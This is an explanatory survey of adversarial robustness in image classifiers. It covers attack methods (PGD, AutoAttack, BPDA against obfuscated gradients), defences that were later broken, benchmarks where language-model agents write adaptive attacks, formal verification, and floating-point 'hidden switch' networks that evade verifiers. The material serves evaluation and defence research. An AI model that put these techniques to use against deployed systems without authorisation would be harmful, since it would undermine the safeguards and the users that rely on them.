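An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that the classifier labels differently than people do, so the attacker doesn't need a test point. For instance, the attacker can use an image generator to make pictures of birds until the classifier labels one a bicycle.

In the bounded test, the label comes from the test point. Here the only label is the class the attacker asked the generator for, and the generator may not have produced it. Even rare generator mistakes matter, because the attacker looks for pictures where the classifier disagrees with the requested label, and a correctly classified generator mistake is one of these. If a generator makes 100,000 "birds", 1% of them aren't birds, and the classifier labels all of those correctly but mislabels 0.1% of the real birds, the attacker finds 1,099 apparent errors, of which only 99 are genuine.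 People therefore have to check the pictures that appear to fool the classifier, not just a random sample of the generator's output.

Tests that rely on human judges need a rule for disagreements. Brown and colleagues require every judge to agree, which keeps out doubtful cases but also discards some real errors. The number of errors found depends on the generator and on how long the attacker searches. Nobody can certify robustness on "all pictures of birds" without a formal description of that set.

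### From one region to another

Developers can't train on every region, so they hope robustness in one will carry over to others. It often fails to carry over from one norm to another, or from a norm ball to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained against L∞ attacks on the same grid of rotations and shifts. The MNIST network scored 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network.

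Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attack unforeseen if its region contains the training region and more besides. They prove a limit on how much the average worst-case loss can rise from the training region to the larger one:

rise in loss ≤ ρ × σ × V.

V, the variation, is the largest distance between the network's internal outputs for any two pictures in the larger region, averaged over test points. The constants ρ and σ limit how steeply the loss and the last part of the network can change with their inputs. If these internal outputs hardly vary across the larger region, the loss can't rise much.

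A developer who doesn't know the larger region can't compute V. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that low variation in the training region implies low variation in the larger one. They prove this for some linear systems and norm balls. For neural networks, they have only measurements, which fit the assumption for L2 and L∞ balls. They also warn that the limit can be very loose.

The theory suggests penalizing variation in the training region. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks of radius 8/255. In the last five rows of the table, the network also had to withstand the original L∞ attack.

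| Test | Ordinary adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| L∞, radius 12/255 | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| L2, radius 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Smooth spatial distortion | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Recolouring | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| All of these attacks | 2.5% | 12.6% |

Robustness carried over completely to recolouring but hardly at all to spatial distortion. The penalty helped most where the original network was weakest, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The network still failed on seven of every eight pictures when the attacker could choose among all the attacks.

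Training in a broader region gives better protection against a mix of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ImageNet-100 networks against five kinds of attack: L∞, L2, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. A network trained only on L∞ attacks classified 0.5% of pictures correctly under all five, and one trained on L2 attacks 12.3%. Training on perceptual attacks raised this to 32.5%, although none of the five was used in training. But the perceptual region already contains many of the images these attacks can produce, as Dai and colleagues point out, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to changes outside the training region.

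Blur, weather effects and digital corruption test robustness without an attacker. Wong and Kolter compared CIFAR-10 networks on the 12 kinds of corruption used to train their generator and on three others.

| Training | Unaltered | The 12 kinds | Three other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
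| Adversarial, learned region | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% |

Training in norm balls helped with damage that lies far outside them, but lowered performance on unaltered pictures by about five points. Training in the learned region helped more and barely lowered performance on unaltered pictures. But the three other kinds of damage were also forms of blur, weather and digital damage, so they don't show how the network would perform on quite different damage.

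Results were less encouraging for real changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter trained networks to label the material at each pixel, using photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training in a region of lighting changes learned by a generator raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting the generator could produce. But it lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 41.7% under the real lighting in the test photographs.

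## Searching the region for errors

After choosing a region, the tester has to find out whether it contains an error. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture can hold about 10^3780 pictures, far too many to try one by one. A computer that had checked a trillion pictures a second since the universe began would have checked about 4 × 10^29, enough to cover every combination of settings for 24 of the 3,072 values in a picture.

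Random sampling rarely finds errors either, because random changes mostly cancel out. Most attacks therefore use the gradient to decide where to look.

### Following the gradient

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, the single full-radius step that Goodfellow's team applied to the panda. It is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network the gradient at the test point only indicates how the loss changes nearby, and the best direction may change well before a pixel value has moved eight steps. The attack also tries only one picture, so it misses an error that appears when a value rises by three steps but is gone by eight.

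Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. With r_t as the perturbation after t steps, the version that Bartoldson and colleagues use is

r_t = proj[ r_(t−1) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + r_(t−1)) ],

where α is the step size and proj is the projection onto the region. One run works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the region.
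2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered picture, and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the region if it has left.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Here is one update for a picture with two pixel values, using an invented gradient, a radius of eight pixel steps and a step size of two.

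| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Test point | 100 | 200 |
| Random starting perturbation | +7 | −3 |
| Gradient of the loss there | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 |
| Perturbation after the step | +9 | −5 |
| Perturbation after projection | +8 | −5 |
| New picture | 108 | 195 |

Both values move by 2 because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, even though the first value's gradient is eight times as large. The projection then trims the first change from +9 to +8. If the gradient at the new picture is (−0.2, −0.4), the next perturbation is (+6, −7), so the first value reverses direction, which cannot happen in a one-step attack.

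Bartoldson and colleagues run ten updates with a step size of 2/255 when they train networks. A pixel value can move a total of 20/255, which is more than enough to cross the ball's full width of 16/255. They run 40 updates when they measure robustness to fit their scaling laws.

A run can still get stuck at a low peak of the loss, so testers often restart from new random points. If one run has a 20% chance of finding an error, ten independent runs have an 89% chance. Restarts don't help if the gradient leads every run away from the error.

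### What a failed search shows

If an attack finds an altered picture in the region that the classifier mislabels, the classifier is not robust at that test point. Anyone can confirm this by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier once, without knowing how the attack worked. If the attack finds nothing, the region may be free of errors or the attack may have missed one.

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test points at which every search failed to find an error. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same test points, because a search can miss errors that exist. A classifier that scores 60% is therefore not necessarily more robust than one that scores 55%, since the search may have worked less well on the first.

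Running several attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy if they succeed on different pictures. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test pictures correctly. One attack fools it on pictures 1 to 40, and another on pictures 21 to 50. The attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 70% separately but 50% together, because a picture counts as a failure if either attack succeeds.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show in *RobustBench* how better attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. They attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 test pictures, 46 of which it labelled correctly before the attack. Under basic PGD, it still labelled 29 correctly (58%). A better version of PGD reduced this to 27, and the same search with a different loss reduced it to 26 (52%). On the full test set, the network's robust accuracy is 59.53% under stronger attacks than these. The 52% is lower because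 the sample is small, with a standard error of about seven points.

### Searching for the nearest error

PGD searches for any error within a fixed radius. Other attacks search for the error closest to the test point, including the one Szegedy's team used in 2013. Scionis and colleagues adapted a form of PGD to find the closest error by letting the radius change during the run. The attack estimates the first radius by treating the classifier as linear near the test point. Whenever it finds an error, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise it increases the radius.

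One run on each test point is then enough to draw a whole robustness curve, though some of the distances may be too large. Suppose an error lies 3.9/255 from a test point, but the attack finds only one at 5.1/255. A tester would wrongly count the classifier as robust at a radius of 4/255, but correctly count it as a failure at 8/255.

### AutoAttack

A tester who runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice makes the classifier look robust. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

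- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. At set points in the run it checks its progress, and if it has stalled, it halves the step and goes back to the best picture so far. "CE" stands for the usual cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The standard version aims at the likeliest wrong labels one after another.
- FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the nearest error. It treats the decision boundary as flat, moves to where the boundary should be, and repeats this while staying close to the test point.
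- Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It changes square blocks of the picture at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

The second loss guards against a simple failure. Take the classifier with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the first section, and multiply all its scores by 200. The ranking of the labels stays the same for every picture, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second label is now about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient become zero too, and an attack that relies on them has no direction to follow. The untargeted form of the other loss is

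DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 200, to 400, 200 and 0, leaves it at −0.5, so its gradient does not vanish.

AutoAttack takes much more computation than PGD. Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the network and find that AutoAttack can use 7,566 at a single radius. A 40-step PGD run needs about 80. Bartoldson and colleagues report that their PGD test gives scores only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack's. PGD is therefore good enough for tracking progress during training, at least on networks whose gradients are informative.

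### Gradients that mislead

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is zero or random, or points in a useless direction, even if the region is full of errors. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in a 2018 paper. An older name is gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 and passes the result to an ordinary network. A very small change to a value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. This would make the network seem robust. It isn't, because raising a value from 100 to 105 switches the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker capable of changing each value by up to eight can therefore often change an input to the network by 16.

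Athalye's team dealt with steps like this using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces them only in the gradient calculation. The attack runs the real rounding when it computes the classifier's answer, but treats the rounding as leaving every value unchanged when it computes the gradient. This gives the attack a useful direction, and any error it finds is genuine because the real classifier made it.

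An attacker can also make perturbations for a similar network without the defence and try them on the defended one, or use a search that needs no gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

Some symptoms reveal hidden gradients. A gradient-free attack normally does worse than one that can use the gradient, so if it finds errors that PGD missed, something is wrong with the gradient. Every useful classifier fails at a very large radius, so measured accuracy that stays high there also shows that the attack isn't working.

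### Defences that failed a second test

Developers have repeatedly published defences that other researchers then broke. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective. Researchers rarely get credit for breaking just one, so they tend to break many at once. According to the same paper, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and Athalye's team broke eight defences in 2018. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and other researchers broke thirteen with adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. In a 2022 paper, researchers broke nine defences that adapt to each picture as they classify it.

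The 2020 result is the most worrying of these because the need for adaptive attacks was well known by then. Many of the developers had tried them on their own defences, but their attacks were too weak. Once a defence appears to work, its developer has little reason to keep looking for a better attack, unlike an outsider who wants to break it.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and each one is different, which makes the scores hard to compare. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, run AutoAttack on every entry. They argue that a standard test can be accurate for most classifiers if the leaderboard restricts which ones it accepts. Croce and colleagues explain that the leaderboard generally accepts only classifiers that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and don't solve an optimisation problem for each picture. The maintainers also invite other researchers to submit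 stronger attacks, and publish the lowest score found for each classifier.

Three entries on RobustBench show why this second column of scores matters. Each is an already robust network with an added component. One component came from a type of network called a neural ODE. The other two are versions of MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values.

| Component added | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
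|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack, the components seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Stronger attacks then pushed all three scores below those of the original networks. Testers attacked the neural ODE with perturbations made for the original network, and MeanSparse with BPDA. The components had therefore made AutoAttack less effective rather than removing errors.

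Even without such components, published scores can be too high. The leaderboard lists one CIFAR-10 network from 2020 at 58% as reported by its developers and 53.42% under AutoAttack. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score between zero and 1.35%.

### The best scores so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255. That is the second MeanSparse network's score against AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under the best known attack, which puts that network second at 73.10%, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 73.71%.

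| Test | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Ordinary networks score zero on ImageNet and on both CIFAR-10 tests. The best robust score is lower on ImageNet than on the first CIFAR-10 test, even though the radius is smaller. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the best robust network there gets more than a fifth of the unaltered pictures wrong.

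On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Mądry's team published in 2017 scores 44.04%. A 2019 network reached 59.53%, and progress has since been slower, with scores of 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Part of the remaining gap comes from attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels. Bunzel's survey includes 98 networks for this test, none later than 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best recent work.

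*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher score for a newer defence, which replaces the last layer of networks that are already robust. The new layer compares the network's internal values for a picture with a typical set of values for each class, called a prototype, and chooses the class with the nearest prototype. Each prototype combines a long-run average from training with an average over the pictures that the network is classifying at the same time. The defence groups those pictures by the classes that the old last layer predicts for them. A tiny perturbation can switch one of those predictions and change a prototype abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect this change.

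Wang recognised that standard attacks would make the defence look more robust than it was. An early version, which formed its prototypes from only the current pictures, appeared robust until Wang attacked the old last layer. To test the final version, Wang attacked the old layer and a smoothed copy of the whole defence, then tried the resulting pictures on the real defence. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the real defence. The new layer raised the score of Bartoldson's network from 74.1% to 76.4%, and that of the best ImageNet network in the study from 58.3% to 60.6%.

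These gains are about the size of those that vanished for MeanSparse, so it is too early to treat 76.4% as a record. Wang's attacks were also slightly weaker than AutoAttack on the unmodified network, leaving 74.1% instead of 73.71%. And because the prototypes depend on the other pictures in the batch, changing those pictures can change the defence's answer. Robustness is defined for a classifier that gives each picture a single answer, so a full test would also have to specify who chooses the rest of the batch.

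### Better combinations of attacks

AutoAttack has used much the same four attacks since 2020. Scionis and colleagues instead had a program choose which attacks to combine. They began with seven methods for finding the nearest error, some of which work in only one or two norms, and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. The program started with no attacks and, at each stage, gave more computing time to whichever attack most improved the results for the time spent.

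They built the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. To score an attack, they compared its robustness curve with the lowest curve that all their methods could produce together. A score of 100% means the two curves match. AutoAttack works at one radius at a time, so they ran it at about ten radii for each network and joined the results. The table gives average scores on the 13 test networks, with the new combinations limited to 12,000 passes through the network.

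| Norm | AutoAttack | New combination | Networks on which the new one did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The L∞ gain is small, which is reassuring for the many published scores that rely on AutoAttack in that norm. In L2, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks with only 4,000 passes, and it produced the entire curve within those passes. For L0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the combinations scored at least 98.1% on every test network.

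An attack can score near 100% and still miss the true nearest errors, because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks, and all of them could miss the same error. These attacks also follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could cause them all to miss errors. Testing such a defence still requires an attack designed for it.

### AI agents as testers

Designing an adaptive attack means reading someone else's code, working out why standard attacks fail, and writing a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do this on their own. Success is easy to check because a program can count how many of the resulting pictures stay inside the region and fool the classifier.

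Carlini and colleagues narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 that proposed distinct defences and came with code. For most of these, they could not get the code to run after a few hours' work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Human testers also can't easily recheck a defence that no longer runs. Carlini and colleagues ended up with 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers, and added 24 defences from a teaching course, whose code is deliberately short and clear.

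The agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, received a defence's code and 1,000 images. It had to alter the images within the usual L∞ radii (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. They divided the task into four steps and recorded for how many of the 51 real defences each agent completed each step.

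| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get its scores | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Compute a usable gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Break the defence with PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best agent broke 11 real defences, or about 21%, and failed on most of the others before attacking them. It couldn't get 20 of them to accept a picture and return scores in the required form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

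Misleading gradients stopped many of the other attempts. In one case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that summed the pixel values. The program then ran without errors, but the resulting direction was useless. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the best agent never identified a fix, although human experts had published remedies years earlier. Giving the agents the paper that described a successful attack on the defence barely helped.

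The agents did much better on the teaching exercises than on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises but nearly twice as many real defences as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tester who chose between them by their exercise results would have picked the one that did worse on real defences.

In a later version of the benchmark paper, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. More capable models have appeared since, so agents can probably break more of these defences now. Some of the successful attacks may not work on the original defences, because Carlini and colleagues had to simplify a few of them or guess their settings.

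Even in the first version, attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At that price, developers could have an agent attack every new defence before they publish it. Any break it found would save other researchers from having to find it later. If the agent failed, the developers would still have only an upper bound on the defence's robustness, and in these experiments the agents most often failed because they couldn't get the code to work.

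## Proving that a region contains no errors

Because attacks can miss errors, only a proof can show that a region has none. The 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition included 60 test cases, some with errors planted where PGD was unlikely to find them. A simple program that searched with PGD found none of the planted errors (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The strongest program, written by the team that supplied the cases, found 45 of them.

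A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a region contains no errors. It computes limits on the classifier's scores that hold for every input in the region, rather than trying inputs one at a time. It can return a proof, a misclassified input or no answer. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the classifier is robust.

Certified accuracy is the share of test points that a classifier labels correctly and for which a sound verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the region. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

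### Interval bounds on a two-input network

Most verifiers work on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a very small network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

score = h₂ − h₁ + 0.15.

The network's answer is correct if the score is positive. At the test point (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.35. In an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around this point, each input can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

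Interval bound propagation passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₂.
3. The score is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05.

This bound is below zero, so it proves nothing, even though the network is robust in this region. The calculation combined the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, but no input produces both. h₂ is 0 only at (0.4, 0.4), where h₁ is also 0, and h₁ is 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), where h₂ is also 0.2. The true minimum score over the region is 0.15, which occurs at both points.

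Tighter bounds keep track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing h₁ with this line gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75,

which is smallest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.05. That is enough for a proof.

Splitting the region at x₁ = 0.5 also works. If x₁ is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.1, and interval bounds show that the score is at least 0.05. If x₁ is at least 0.5, h₂ is at least 0.1, and the score is again at least 0.05. A verifier can also split on whether a ReLU is active. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU is active and the score is exactly 2x₂ − 0.65. Otherwise, it is inactive and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.65. The second ReLU needs no split because its input is never negative in this region.

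| Method | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole region | −0.05 |
| Intervals after halving the range of x₁ | 0.05 |
| Straight-line bound on h₁ | 0.05 |
| Splitting on the first ReLU | 0.15 (exact) |

### Exact verification

Once a verifier fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear, and the verifier can quickly check that case for errors with standard methods. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

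*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of this splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets their values temporarily break the ReLU's rule. It then corrects these violations one by one while searching for an input that causes an error, and splits on a ReLU only when corrections are not enough. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which were prototypes for a collision-warning system for drones.

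Katz and colleagues also argued that finding an error in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the misclassified input itself as the solution to check, but had not shown that its exact value could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, because fixing these leaves only a linear problem.

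The other half shows that a fast method for finding errors would also solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a formula that a network can use to check each condition, 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), where each r is 1 for true and 0 for false. The result is 1 if any of the three values is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The translation requires every input to be 0 or 1, but the original proof allowed some values in between. To exclude these, Sälzer and Lange add a part that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

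The problem is just as hard for networks with only one hidden layer. It is also hard for very narrow networks, which *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves by encoding all the true and false values in the digits of a single input. Proving that no error exists is the complement of finding one, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is co-NP-complete. However, these results concern the worst case. In a small region, many ReLUs can't change state, so a verifier can often finish after far fewer splits than the worst case requires.

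Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines cheap bounds with splitting:

1. Compute a lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label.
2. If the bound is positive, this part of the region is free of errors.
3. If it isn't, split the part in two, either at a ReLU or by halving the range of an input, and return to step 1 for each half.
4. Stop when every part has a positive bound, an error turns up or time runs out.

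The program α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, uses straight-line bounds like the one above. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible and processes many parts at once on a graphics processor.

### Network sizes in VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification programs, run every program on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Thirteen programs took part in 2026. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

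α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 errors found. Nearly a third of the cases involved tiny networks with about 4,000 weights, so its results on individual tests are more informative.

| Test | Weights | Cases | Proofs | Errors found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings (the networks from 2017) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
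| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers, L∞ 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017 some of the proofs for the collision networks took days and others never finished, but three programs now solve all 186 cases within about two minutes each. Some of the 18 VGG-16 regions allow a change to only one pixel, which makes that result less impressive. The sets for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers are harder than a random sample because their designers left out cases that a basic method could prove.

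The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

### Certified accuracy and attack results

Verifiers do much better on networks trained to be easy to verify. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed with intervals, whereas adversarial training uses an attack to estimate that loss. Surprisingly, training with loose interval bounds produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, possibly because tighter bounds make the training loss change abruptly.

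In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma combine the two approaches. They first adversarially train a "teacher" network. They then train a second network, the "student", to give attacked pictures the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, using an interval loss to keep the student easy to verify. They check the students with α,β-CROWN and attack them with AutoAttack.

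| Test (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |

The student's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must be between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher is more accurate, with 73.55% on clean pictures and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier couldn't prove it robust at any of the first ten test points within 1,000 seconds each. It is therefore unknown whether the teacher makes errors near those points. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at the same radius, about twice the robust accuracy proven for the student.

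The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, an earlier network that isn't built from ReLUs. SortNet is designed so that no score can change by more than the L∞ distance the picture moves, a Lipschitz bound of 1. A lead of more than 16/255 over every other label is therefore enough to prove that the label stays the same within a radius of 8/255, without search or splitting. SortNet does worse than the student elsewhere, with 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

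Such a bound must hold everywhere in the region, not just at the points checked. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise violations at randomly sampled points near the training images, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

Computing time can also limit certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks trained for verification at 2/255. The smaller has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The wider one has only 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on another 14.33% of its test points, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A faster verifier might give the wider network the higher certified accuracy.

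### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify networks of any size because it doesn't examine their layers. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x and returns the label that f gives most often.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard formula in 2019. If f gives the top label with probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g's answer is constant within an L2 distance of

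R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −2.326, so R = (0.5/2) × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

A flat decision boundary shows where the formula comes from. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the correct side, x must be 2.326 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 1.16. Moving x that far straight toward the boundary leaves half the copies on each side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary with the same probabilities lets a smaller move change the answer.

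The radius is more than twice the usual L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. It guarantees an L∞ radius of about 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.8/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, which is less than one step in pixel value.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may still mislabel pictures inside the ball, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use g, which runs f many times for each picture. The network also has to recognise pictures under heavy noise, with a standard deviation of about 128 pixel steps in this example.

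Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so testers estimate it by sampling. Suppose they choose the likely top label with one set of noisy copies, then find that f gives this label to all 688 copies in a fresh set. If p_A were below 0.99, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so the radius of 1.16 holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if f gave the label to all of 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to 1.9. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation pictures because certification needs so many samples.

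### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs treat a network's values as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 because the format can't store 2^24 + 1, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

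In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like these to build networks with hidden switches. Such a network behaves normally in exact arithmetic but swaps its answers on a computer with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs these networks produce on a real computer. A proof in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it describes a different network from the one in use.

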